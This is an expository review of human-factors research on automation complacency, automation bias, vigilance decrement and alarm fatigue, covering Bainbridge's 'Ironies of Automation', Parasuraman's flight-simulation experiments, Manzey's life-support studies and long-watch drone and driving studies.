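# Automation complacency and how operators of partly automated systems respond to warnings

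## What partial automation leaves for the operator to do

In partial automation, a machine does most of a task and a person, the operator, supervises it or takes the cases it cannot handle. For example, a car with Level 2 driving automation steers itself and holds its speed on a motorway, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The driver has to notice when the system goes wrong, for instance when it follows an old lane marking towards a barrier. The driver also has to take over when the system meets something it cannot manage, such as rain so heavy that its cameras lose the lane lines. On most trips, neither situation arises.

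Airline pilots, control-room operators, nurses whose patients are on monitors and people who check the output of AI systems all have jobs of this kind. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have written about the problems with these jobs for decades. Much of what they say goes back to a five-page paper from 1983.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) is mostly about process plants, where operators in a control room look after a process that largely runs by itself. Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient will automate every task he or she knows how to specify. This leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody picked these tasks because people are good at them, and the designer may have given little thought to helping operators do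 them.

Operators' manual skills decay without use, especially their fine timing. An experienced operator who has to move a process to a new level makes a few well-judged adjustments and the output settles at its target, whereas a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. A veteran who has spent years watching the automatic controls may therefore handle the plant like a beginner when those controls fail. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice could make up for it. She mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would have no such experience.

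Even a well-practised operator who has to take over suddenly lacks a sense of what the process has been doing. In manually run plants, operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to pick this up. An operator who must act at once has much less information to work with. A process that needs a person to step in also usually has something wrong with it and requires unusual actions, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment, but is likely to be neither. The driver in the self-steering car is in the same position if the system stops steering on a wet bend after an hour of uneventful motorway driving.

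Partial automation leaves the operator to monitor the system, a task Bainbridge thought humanly impossible, at least where failures are unlikely. Bainbridge cited early vigilance research for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even a perfectly alert operator could not check the computer's decisions in real time, because it makes them faster than a person could and takes more variables into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. It is also unclear why the operator's judgement should be good enough to overrule the computer if the plant's owners bought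 it because human judgement was inadequate.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She suggested practical remedies but saw problems with most of them. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. Managers could stage computer failures to keep operators alert, but the operators would then stop trusting the computer. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault also hides it until it is beyond control. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they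 should not build the plant.

*Ironies of Automation* draws on other people's studies and on plants that Bainbridge knew, not on an experiment of its own. Its argument about fading skill has since gained some clinical support. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites work by Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, in which detection during procedures without AI declined after clinics had introduced AI-assisted detection. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the same period, but a decline is what Bainbridge would have expected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends her argument to people who oversee AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It also develops her worry about later generations, arguing that people who use agents from the start may never acquire the skills they would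 need to step in.

### What counts as complacency

Bainbridge remarked in passing that operators will not monitor automatic controls effectively if the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. Researchers call this automation complacency. Definitions vary, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that they generally share three parts: a person monitors an automated system, the person checks it less often than some norm requires, and performance suffers because the person misses a failure, acts wrongly or acts too late.

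The norm is hard to establish, and the definition is of little use without it. Without a norm, an investigator can only infer from a missed failure that the pilot checked too little, and then explain the miss by the lack of checking. Merritt and colleagues call this somewhat circular. It also confuses carelessness with bad luck, since a driver who checks the mirrors every few seconds can still miss a motorcycle and one who never checks may get home safely.

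Setting a norm means putting a price on looking. Suppose that each check costs $c$ in time lost from other work, that the machine fails $\lambda$ times an hour, and that a failure does damage $d$ for every hour it goes unnoticed. An operator who checks every $T$ hours then pays $c/T$ an hour for checking. A failure lasts $T/2$ on average before the next check, so late detection costs about $\lambda dT/2$ an hour. The total is smallest when

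$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda d}}.$$

On these assumptions, if a machine fails a hundredth as often, it is sensible for the operator to check it a tenth as often. An operator who checks it only a hundredth as often is checking too little, even if no failure has shown this yet.

Different assumptions lead to different standards for how often operators should check automation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to the ways people can divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task among several. In that model, the best rate of checking is the same however reliable the automation is. By this standard, people in earlier experiments whose automation had constant, high reliability did monitor inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which one would not expect if complacency explained their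 poor monitoring.

The choice of norm matters outside the laboratory because calling someone "complacent" is also an accusation. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the word's use in safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's 2000 objection that the term serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be at fault. The article also shows how broadly investigators use the word. British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined, going back to 2005. In a 2015 near miss outside Doncaster that had nothing to do with automation, a team had walked back from the work site with trains running, come to no harm, and assumed they could do the same after lunch.

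Automation researchers have narrowed the term "complacency" to a question of where operators direct their attention. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, as in monitoring experiments from 1993. Eye-tracking studies fit this account. Operators who missed failures had looked less at the automated display, and two attempts to fix the problem by moving that display to the centre of the screen did not work. A survey of 475 online workers by Merritt and colleagues offers weaker evidence, because what people say they would do is only a rough guide to where they look. Attitudes towards monitoring predicted how often respondents said they would check a machine in imagined situations (a correlation of 0.42 in size), while an older questionnaire,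 mostly about trust in machines, showed no significant relation.

### Automation bias, the vigilance decrement and alarm fatigue

Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or relying on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine because a warning names it, although the engine's own gauges read normal. That pilot may be watching the instruments closely, so automation bias differs from complacency, which concerns how often someone looks. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) nevertheless treats the two as related causes of overuse, with lack of attention central to both. When a failure triggers no alarm and the operator misses it, either term could apply.

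The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, as a watch goes on. A guard watching a bank of camera screens may spot an intruder in the first ten minutes and miss one an hour later. This decline results from time on watch and can occur even if the guard does not trust any machine. A complacent operator, by contrast, may check too little from the first minute because they already trust the machine from earlier use.

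Alarm fatigue is a decline in how people respond to warnings when there are too many of them. On a ward where monitors sound all day, mostly for loose sensors or brief readings that need no treatment, a nurse may start to respond slowly or silence the sixth alarm from the same bed without going to look. The cry-wolf effect is the part of this decline caused by earlier false alarms. Alarm fatigue also includes the effect of having so many alarms, including accurate ones that call for no action.

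### Compliance, reliance and the four outcomes of a warning

Drnec and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that operators' stated trust in a machine does not reliably predict how they use it. Some people report high trust and then choose manual control, while others report low trust and still depend on a poor system, particularly when they are busy. The reviewers therefore favour two terms that describe only behaviour, compliance and reliance, which Joachim Meyer distinguished for warning systems in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is taking the action a warning indicates when it sounds, and reliance is taking the absence of a warning to mean that all is well.

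In Meyer's example, a cockpit light warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. The pilot complies by turning on the carburettor heat when the light comes on, and relies on the light by leaving the heat off and not looking for signs of ice because the light is off. Each moment of flight falls into one of four categories.

| | Ice present | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| **Light on** | Correct warning | False alarm |
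| **Light off** | Miss | Correct silence |

Compliance means acting on a warning, which saves the engine if the warning is correct and wastes a little effort if it is false. A pilot who relies on the system doesn't check the engine while no warning sounds. This avoids needless checks, but the engine may be lost if the system misses a fault. The pilot who shut down a healthy engine complied too much and the nurse who silenced the sixth alarm complied too little, while a complacent operator relies on the system too much.

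The pilot sees the light but not the ice, and so cannot tell which column applies, but learns from experience roughly how often the light has been right. The positive predictive value is the share of warnings with a real hazard behind them, and false alarms lower it. The negative predictive value is the share of silences with no hazard behind them, and misses lower it. Much of the research that Drnec and colleagues reviewed suggests that false alarms damage only compliance and misses damage only reliance, though the effects may not be that separate.

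An experiment in *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* varied both predictive values and measured how people set their threshold for acting and how fast they responded. Compliance did not change with the negative predictive value, which is irrelevant once a warning has sounded, but reliance changed with the positive predictive value, which is equally irrelevant while the system is silent. People's own estimates of their confidence showed neither effect. So when a warning light often comes on for nothing, the pilot takes it less seriously when it is on and also becomes less willing to leave the carburettor alone when it is off.

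### How much work, how good a warning, whose pace

Cases of partial automation differ in how much active work the operator has, how good the warnings are, and who sets the pace.

Having too much or too little to do can impair an operator's performance. Other tasks draw attention away from the machine, and *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, a review of 52 papers by Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), reports that people who are multitasking take longer to resume control. Removing those tasks may not be the answer, however. *Attention and automation*, by Young and Stanton, proposes that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit a light workload, so drivers with nothing to do would have less attention available when they have to take over. Young and Stanton put forward this theory because few people had tried to explain why too little work harms performance. If it is right,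 a system that gives its operator less to do in normal running also leaves that operator less able to help in an emergency.

How much the operator has to notice unaided depends on the quality of the warnings. A driver who gets a reliable chime ten seconds before the system disengages has a very different job from one whose car drifts out of its lane without warning, even if both cars steer equally well.

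Bainbridge ended her paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody hurries them but are less effective under time pressure. This is compatible with the takeover studies in Vu and colleagues' review, where people who felt no time pressure could take longer to resume control, because a fast takeover need not be a good one. The process often determines how much time is available. In some plants, the operator can take several minutes to work out what is happening, but a driver at motorway speed cannot. Employers can also create time pressure in work that could have waited, by setting a quota or countdown or by paying by the item.

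## Flight-simulation experiments on watching a reliable machine

Much of the evidence that people miss a machine's failures when they have other work to do comes from a flight simulation run on a desktop computer. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist then at the Catholic University of America in Washington, and several colleagues used it in the early 1990s to study complacency in pilots. NASA's aviation incident reporting system already had a category for complacency, but the group believed that no experiment had yet isolated its effect on performance.

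### The 1993 experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people, who flew the simulation for four half-hour sessions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described what appears to be the first experiment in more detail. That experiment had 24 participants aged 19 to 43, who each did three jobs at once.

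The participant used a joystick to keep a drifting circular target in the centre of a window, and switched fuel pumps on and off to hold the aircraft's two main tanks at a set level. Four gauges beside these tasks showed temperature and pressure, and their pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one of the pointers shifted away from the middle, which counted as a malfunction.

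The computer monitored the gauges. When it caught a malfunction, a red light came on and it corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and only the gauge's pointer showed the fault. The participant then had to notice it and press the key for that gauge. If the participant missed it too, the fault cleared itself after ten seconds. Because the computer gave no warning when it failed, the experiments test reliance and reveal little about compliance.

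For some participants, the computer caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Everyone first practiced all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The experimenters then told them that the computer would take over the gauges and that they should concentrate on steering and fuel. They also told participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

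The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the constant-reliability group caught significantly fewer of the computer's failures. The variable-reliability group was catching more than 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group stayed at a low level. Two of the seven conference papers collected in Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (1993) report average detection in the 1993 study as about 32%. That figure must describe the constant-reliability group, since the other group did much better. When people monitored the gauges manually, they caught about 75%.

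The experimenters switched off the automation for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but never reached the variable-reliability group's level.

### Why constant reliability made detection worse

The researchers had predicted this result from an idea that the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. People form an impression of a device when they first use it. If it behaves the same way every time after that, the impression hardens and they stop examining the device. An operator has no reason to reconsider a computer that misses two malfunctions in every block, but does have reason to reconsider one that misses two in one block and seven in the next. The researchers also correctly predicted that the groups would perform alike at first and diverge over time.

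Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out some less interesting explanations. The variable-reliability group did not achieve its accuracy by responding more slowly, and both groups had been good at spotting malfunctions by hand. The number of failures also did not seem to matter. When that number stayed constant, people with seven failures to find in each block did no better or worse than people with two. This last comparison is weak, though, because it splits one part of a group of 24 in half, and a test with so few people could easily miss a sizeable difference.

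Another possible explanation does not depend on hardened impressions. If the computer has always missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, checking the gauges shows the operator only whether a pointer is off centre at that moment. If the computer was much worse ten minutes ago, checking also helps the operator work out how bad it is now. Checking is then more useful, so even a perfectly calculating operator would do it more often. This explanation fits the last 20 minutes less well, however. By then, the constant-reliability group had 16 uncorrected malfunctions in each block to learn from, and it still lagged behind.

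The effect also depended on the other two tasks. When Parasuraman and colleagues took away the steering and the fuel, so that people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently. It then made no difference whether the computer's reliability was constant or variable. With nothing competing for their eyes, a look at the gauges cost them nothing, whatever they thought of the computer. So a good opinion of the machine was not enough to make people miss its failures, at least in sessions of this length. It seems to matter because people who cannot attend to everything use it to decide what to neglect. (Operators who have almost no other task for hours on end have different problems.)

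A companion experiment in the 1992 report supports the same conclusion. When the computer took over the steering, people watching the gauges themselves spotted malfunctions more accurately. The benefit faded with practice, presumably because doing both tasks at once had become easier.

### A single failure, and experienced pilots

The automation in the 1993 experiment failed between two and seven times every ten minutes, a rate no airline would accept in an autopilot. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once per participant. People were again worse at catching the failure when they had other tasks to do by hand, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early on. The 1993 result therefore does not depend on an unrealistically high failure rate. The greater tendency to miss late failures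 looks like a vigilance decrement on top of complacency. The data are coarse, however, because each participant had only one failure to catch or miss.

Students and other volunteers might also behave differently from professionals. One of the papers in Morrison's collection compares 12 non-pilots with 8 experienced pilots. The pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions when they managed the gauges themselves and about 55% of the computer's failures when it managed them. The researchers concluded that pilots showed the same pattern as everyone else. They did, but their drop of about 15 percentage points was much smaller than the drop of more than 40 in the original experiment. Flying experience may have protected them to some extent, but it is hard to say with only eight pilots.

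### Parasuraman and Manzey's account

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such results to a feedback loop. An operator with several tasks moves some attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Because the machine usually works, nothing bad happens, and the operator learns that doing so was safe. A pilot who checks the engine gauges every minute and always finds them normal may soon check them every two minutes. Only a failure that the pilot notices would reverse this, and a pilot who rarely checks is less likely to notice one.

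They also claimed that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. If so, a second crew member is not a dependable safeguard.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study of pilots by Sarter and Schroeder that supports the claim about experts. The pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane, which call for different responses. An automated aid helped them when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A wrong aid did more harm when it also recommended what to do.

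One result from the 1992 report fits the attentional account less well. If the constant-reliability group had moved their attention from the gauges to the other tasks, they should have steered and managed fuel better than the variable-reliability group, but they did not do significantly better. Perhaps a little extra attention made no difference to those tasks, or the scores were too noisy to show the difference. (In the companion experiment, fuel scores varied greatly from person to person.) The eye-tracking studies are better evidence that attention moves.

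### Whether it is a mistake to check rarely

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures alone cannot show complacency. An operator who checks a reliable machine as often as is sensible will still miss some of the failures that come and go between checks. If the machine is very reliable, sensible checks may be so infrequent that the operator misses most of these failures. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter has to show that the operator checked less often than the best policy for that task requires.

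Hypothetical point values can show when it is worth checking the gauges in the flight simulation. A malfunction lasted ten seconds, so an operator who looked every ten seconds, or 60 times per block, would catch every failure. Suppose the operator loses one point for each look, because steering suffers, and ten points for each missed failure. If the computer leaves seven failures in a block, the operator loses 60 points by looking every ten seconds and 70 by never looking, and so should look. If it leaves only two, the operator loses just 20 points by never looking, so the best policy is to ignore the gauges and miss both failures.

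Looking less often, but not giving up entirely, does not help. Someone who looks every 20 seconds makes half as many looks and catches half the failures. More generally, if the computer leaves $n$ failures in a block and the operator looks often enough to catch a share $p$ of them, the total cost is

$$60p+10n(1-p).$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best policy is always at one end, where the operator catches everything or nothing. The operator should look if $n$ is above six and not if it is below.

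In the real experiment, the experimenters set no penalty for a miss and told participants to concentrate on the other tasks. A participant who ignored the gauges may simply have been following that instruction.

Moray and Inagaki's objection is less convincing as an explanation of the difference between the groups. Participants whose computer had constant low reliability had seven failures to catch in every block, while those with variable reliability had an average of 4.5. However serious a miss was, the people with seven had more reason to look. Yet they seem to have caught a much smaller share, though the samples were small. So at least one of these groups was looking at the wrong rate, unless the variable-reliability group's extra looks were worth making to find out how well the computer was working. That group also caught more failures without any measurable loss in steering or fuel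 management. This suggests that looking interfered little with the other tasks and that the constant-reliability group did too little of it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* found a gain in efficiency over time, which is evidence on the other side.

### Studies that recorded checking directly

Except for the eye-tracking work, these studies inferred how often people looked from how much they missed. Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin recorded people's checks directly in a series of studies. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve or sensor broke, an automated aid raised the alarm and named the fault. In the version they describe, the readings that could confirm the diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, which showed its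 reading for ten seconds. Most faults required between two and four particular readings to confirm, so the experimenters could compare the readings each participant checked with those needed.

In two 2008 studies that used essentially the same task, the aid at some point gave a wrong diagnosis. In one study 21% of participants acted on it, and in the other 75% did. Most of these participants had not properly checked the diagnosis against the available readings. Far fewer saw all the necessary evidence and followed the aid anyway.

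This partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection. The diagnosis sets a standard for checking, and researchers don't have to infer from an error whether the operator looked. But the standard assumes that operators should verify every diagnosis in full. When the aid is almost always right and the operator has other work to do, avoiding an occasional error may not justify that much checking.

Manzey and colleagues tested whether people check less when an aid does more for them. Of the 56 engineering students in the study, some had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, some had one that also recommended repairs, and some had one that carried out the repairs once the student had confirmed its plan. Complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did.

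A second experiment in the same paper suggested that some people had opened a reading that contradicted the aid and still followed the aid's advice. Some seemed to have discounted the reading, and others to have looked at it without taking it in. So a record of clicks can prove that someone failed to check, but it misses people who clicked without really checking.

### Returning the task to manual control

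Bainbridge had suggested that operators run a plant by hand for part of each shift, and Parasuraman's group tested a similar idea. In an experiment in Morrison's collection, 18 non-pilots flew the simulation for three half-hour sessions with the gauges under computer control. Halfway through the second session, the experimenters gave the gauges back for ten minutes to everyone in one group and, in another group, only to people whose detection had fallen below a set standard. A control group kept the automation throughout.

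All three groups caught about 35% of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had a period of manual control caught an average of about 62% afterward. The two methods of deciding who should return to manual control worked about equally well, so on this evidence a designer could use a fixed schedule without measuring performance. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual period. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, likewise concluded that both methods improved monitoring.

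The improvement faded over later blocks. In another experiment, people got the gauges back twice, half an hour apart, and their detection of the computer's failures stayed above its original level. The researchers inferred that a designer could maintain any chosen standard of monitoring by returning the task to people often enough.

It is unclear why this works. While people had the gauges, they had to deal with every malfunction, not only those the computer missed. That may have taught them that the engine was troublesome, or it may have returned the gauges to their regular visual scan. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which presents a computational model of the effect, researchers knew from experiments how to prevent complacency but lacked a strong psychological theory to accompany that knowledge.

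These detection rates leave out the extra malfunctions missed during the manual period itself. Suppose that the computer catches 14 of 16 malfunctions in a ten-minute block and its operator catches 35% of the other two, for a total of about 14.7. An operator who takes over and catches 75% by hand gets only 12, so ten minutes of manual control lets through nearly three extra malfunctions. Afterwards, the operator catches 62% of the computer's two failures, which saves about half a malfunction per block. It would take 50 minutes to make up the loss, even if the improvement did not fade. If the computer catches only 9 of 16, the manual period reduces missed malfunctions from the start, because the operator alone does slightly better than the two together. This arithmetic counts only malfunctions caught in the simulation. Manual control might still be worthwhile with a very good computer if it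 keeps up skills that the operator will need when the computer breaks down completely.

Switching too often can also do harm. In another of the collected experiments, either the participant or the computer could turn on automatic steering for two minutes at a time. In a preliminary analysis, performance got worse as the number of switches rose, though any decline seemed smaller when the participant controlled the switching.

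### Letting trainees experience failures

The Berlin studies tested a different remedy, which was to let people see the life-support aid make mistakes before the critical wrong diagnosis, for instance during training. People who had only seen it work were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checking. Manzey and colleagues later found that a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than good experience with it did, which helps to explain why a few failures might be enough.

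This does not necessarily contradict the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias, because the people who had seen failures were only less inclined to skip checks and could still make errors. Being told that a machine can fail is also different from being caught out by a failure. The experimenters in the original flight simulation told participants that the computer was not completely reliable, but those whose computer had constant reliability still missed most of its failures.

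The advantage of training with failures over manual control is that the real machine can keep doing the task. But the benefit may not last. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about the feedback loop, the operator should gradually check less again after months of correct diagnoses. Trainers might then have to repeat the failures, just as the experimenters had to give the gauges back more than once.

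## Operators who wait for the machine to need them

In the flight simulation, people who had only the gauges to watch were good at catching the computer's failures. But their sessions were short, and there was something to find every few minutes. Many operators watch for much longer with much less to find. A Predator drone operator may work a 12-hour shift and spend most of it watching and waiting (Chu, 2012, *Study shows distractions may alleviate boredom and improve drone operators' performance*).

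### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why radar and sonar operators missed rare signals near the end of a watch. For an experiment he published in 1948, he replaced the radar screen with a blank clock face whose single hand moved in small equal steps, one a second. Participants watched it for two hours and had to report whenever the hand jumped twice the usual distance. This happened twelve times in each half-hour, or about once in every 150 steps.

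Detection fell by 10 to 15% in the first half-hour and more gradually after that. Complacency about a machine cannot explain this, because the participants had no automated system to trust and no other task to attend to. Later experiments found that the decline usually becomes clear within 15 minutes, or sooner if the task is demanding. It mostly affects faint signals, so a tired radar operator may miss a small dim blip but would probably still notice a large flashing one.

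A person who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from everything else, or may just want to be surer before reporting one. Researchers separate the two by also counting false alarms. If $H$ is the share of signals that the person reports and $F$ is the share of non-signals that the person reports by mistake, sensitivity is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who catches 84% of signals with 2.3% false alarms has a $d'$ of 3. If that person later catches only 69%, but false alarms have dropped to 0.6%, $d'$ is still 3. The person can distinguish signals as well as before and has become more reluctant to report them. In most vigilance experiments, false alarms do fall along with detections, and sensitivity changes little. Some of this reluctance may be reasonable, since a participant discovers during the watch how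 rare the signals are.

Researchers disagree about how often the decline occurs outside the laboratory, and Wohleber et al. (2019) describe both positions. Sceptics point out that people in real monitoring jobs often get breaks, and Hancock blames the decline on laboratory displays that bore people and take away their sense of control. Warm and his colleagues argued that automation turns more and more work into monitoring, however good the display, and so makes the decline more likely.

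### Four hours of supervising drones

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied a task much closer to a real job than watching a clock. Participants supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Software scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly, and needed participants' input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

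*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis from the same laboratory (Hart, 2010), appears to describe the same experiment in detail. Participants told the system where to search for hidden targets, identified what it found and approved strikes on hostile targets. The simulation had only four targets and made one findable each hour. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, their own phones and a spare screen with internet access. Each received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card. Thirty people produced complete data.

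The job required 1.87% of the operators' time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. On average, they worked 11.4% of the time, because they kept revising plans and creating searches that nobody had asked for. They worked about the same amount whether the software prompted them every 10 minutes or every 30. Hart took this as a sign that people crave at least a moderate level of work.

Video recordings showed that participants were distracted 44% of the time, for instance reading, checking their phones or talking with their backs to the screen. They spent another 22% of the time doing something else while still monitoring the screen, and only 34% giving it their full attention. The time they spent fully attending fell over the four hours.

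Distraction did less harm than one might expect. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The second best scored only 1% lower, but Cummings and colleagues report that he was distracted for almost a third of it. He switched his attention away and back periodically, and so paid just enough attention to help the automation when it needed him. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. (A later paper from the laboratory, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, puts the second-best performer's figure at about 45%.)

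Chu's article presents this as evidence that a little distraction may improve performance, but the experiment can't establish that. Participants chose when to look away, and those who paid more attention tended to score higher, though the correlation of 0.37 fell just short of the usual standard for significance. The second-best performer shows that someone who chooses the right moments can look away with little harm to their score. He might have done even better if he had looked away less.

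The task also gave operators time to notice a prompt. When a new plan needed approval, a button blinked, and an operator who looked up from a book could still see it. A double jump of Mackworth's clock hand was over in a moment and left nothing to see. Cummings and colleagues report that reaction times to the system's prompts generally decreased over the four hours, even though participants became less able to keep their attention on the task. So a long watch may harm performance much less when the machine signals that it needs help than when the operator has to notice this unprompted.

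Hart found that participants who used the interface more were quicker to find and destroy targets. But their vehicles were worse at tracking targets already found, because each intervention interrupted the automatic planner. These participants also answered the command centre's questions about the mission less accurately.

### Boredom, mind wandering or exhaustion

One explanation for the vigilance decrement is that watching provides too little stimulation, so the operator gets bored and disengages. If so, people should detect more when there are more things to inspect, and a side task should help keep them alert. Young and Stanton's proposal that attention shrinks to fit a light workload leads to similar predictions.

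Another explanation is mind wandering, or having thoughts unrelated to the task, whether on purpose or not. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, report estimates that people spend between 24% and 60% of their time this way. They describe a person whose mind is wandering as partly cut off from the surroundings, so an operator could face the right display and still miss a change on it. If so, misses should be concentrated in the moments when operators' minds wander, and their minds should wander more often as the watch goes on. Existing studies support the second prediction, since people's minds wander more in longer, easier and more familiar tasks.

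Gouraud and colleagues also describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew the approach to an airport in a simulator. The experimenters interrupted them at set times to ask what they were thinking about. When automation was high and the pilots had nothing to do, they were more likely to be thinking about unrelated matters. The automation gave them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended not to use it that way.

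Mind wandering could be connected to complacency. An operator who trusts the machine may give it less attention, which leaves more for other thoughts. But Gouraud and colleagues allow that mind wandering could instead come first and make an operator more prone to complacency.

Warm and others argue that watching is hard work. According to their resource theory, judging whether something is a signal uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. If this is right, people with more to inspect should miss more signals and their performance should decline faster, side tasks should make their performance worse, and they should finish the watch feeling strained.

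Managers need to know which explanation is right because a bored operator needs more to do, while an exhausted one needs less to do or a rest.

### A 40-minute drive with more or less to inspect

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton designed an experiment to decide between too little stimulation and too much demand as explanations. Sixty licensed drivers, with an average age of just under 20, each sat in a simulated car that steered itself down a straight rural road in fog at 60 miles an hour. The car passed a series of junctions with another vehicle stopped at each. Most had stopped safely, but about one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane. The automation could not detect these, so the driver had to press a button on the steering wheel on seeing one. Each stopped vehicle was visible for only about a third of a second.

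Half the drivers passed a stopped vehicle every two seconds, and the other half every four seconds. Within each half, some drivers knew which side the next vehicle would be on, because the sides alternated, and the others did not. This made four groups of 15.

Drivers detected fewer hazards when they did not know where to look and when vehicles came more often. Detection also fell after the first ten minutes and then roughly levelled off. Between the first and last ten minutes, it fell by 6% in the easiest condition and 20% in the hardest. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) gives a slightly different range for this decline, 7 to 21%, and a success rate of close to 88% at best even in the first ten minutes.

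False alarms also fell, so part of the decline came from drivers becoming more reluctant to press the button. The practice drive may have caused this, because about twice as many of its vehicles were dangerous. But sensitivity also fell, meaning drivers became worse at telling a dangerous vehicle from a safe one. They rated the task as mentally demanding and finished it more distressed than they started.

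The researchers concluded that the demands of watching had overloaded the drivers. Their results count against the idea that the drivers simply had too little to do, since the busier groups should then have done better. The evidence that watching used up the drivers' resources is weaker, because almost any theory predicts that people will make more mistakes when they have half as long for each judgement. Resource theory also predicts a faster decline in the busier groups. On average they did decline faster, but the difference was not significant, and groups of 15 may have been too small to show it. Ratings of workload did not differ between the groups. Mind wandering is still a possible explanation, because the experimenters did not ask drivers what they were thinking about.

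Even the easier conditions were busy. A driver who judges a new vehicle every four seconds makes 600 judgements in 40 minutes, far more than most motorway drives would require. The experiment therefore compared a demanding monitoring task with a very demanding one, and did not test how drivers perform when they have almost nothing to judge.

In a US Army study, *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), 22 soldiers watched a map in a drone simulator and responded when a symbol changed or a threat appeared. Each soldier spent two hours with four events a minute and two hours with 19. At the slower rate, accuracy was about 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% for the rest. At the faster rate, it averaged about 91% and did not fall significantly.

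This is consistent with the soldiers having too little to do at the slower rate. But an analysis of both rates together found no significant effects on accuracy, so the difference between the rates may be due to chance. On a second day, accuracy fell at the faster rate too.

The two studies may not conflict. Kelley and colleagues' faster rate, 19 events a minute, was close to the slower rate in the driving experiment, 15 a minute. Perhaps people do best with a moderate number of events, in which case adding work would help a drone operator on a quiet night but hinder a driver in heavy traffic. The tasks were very different, though, and neither study tested the whole range.

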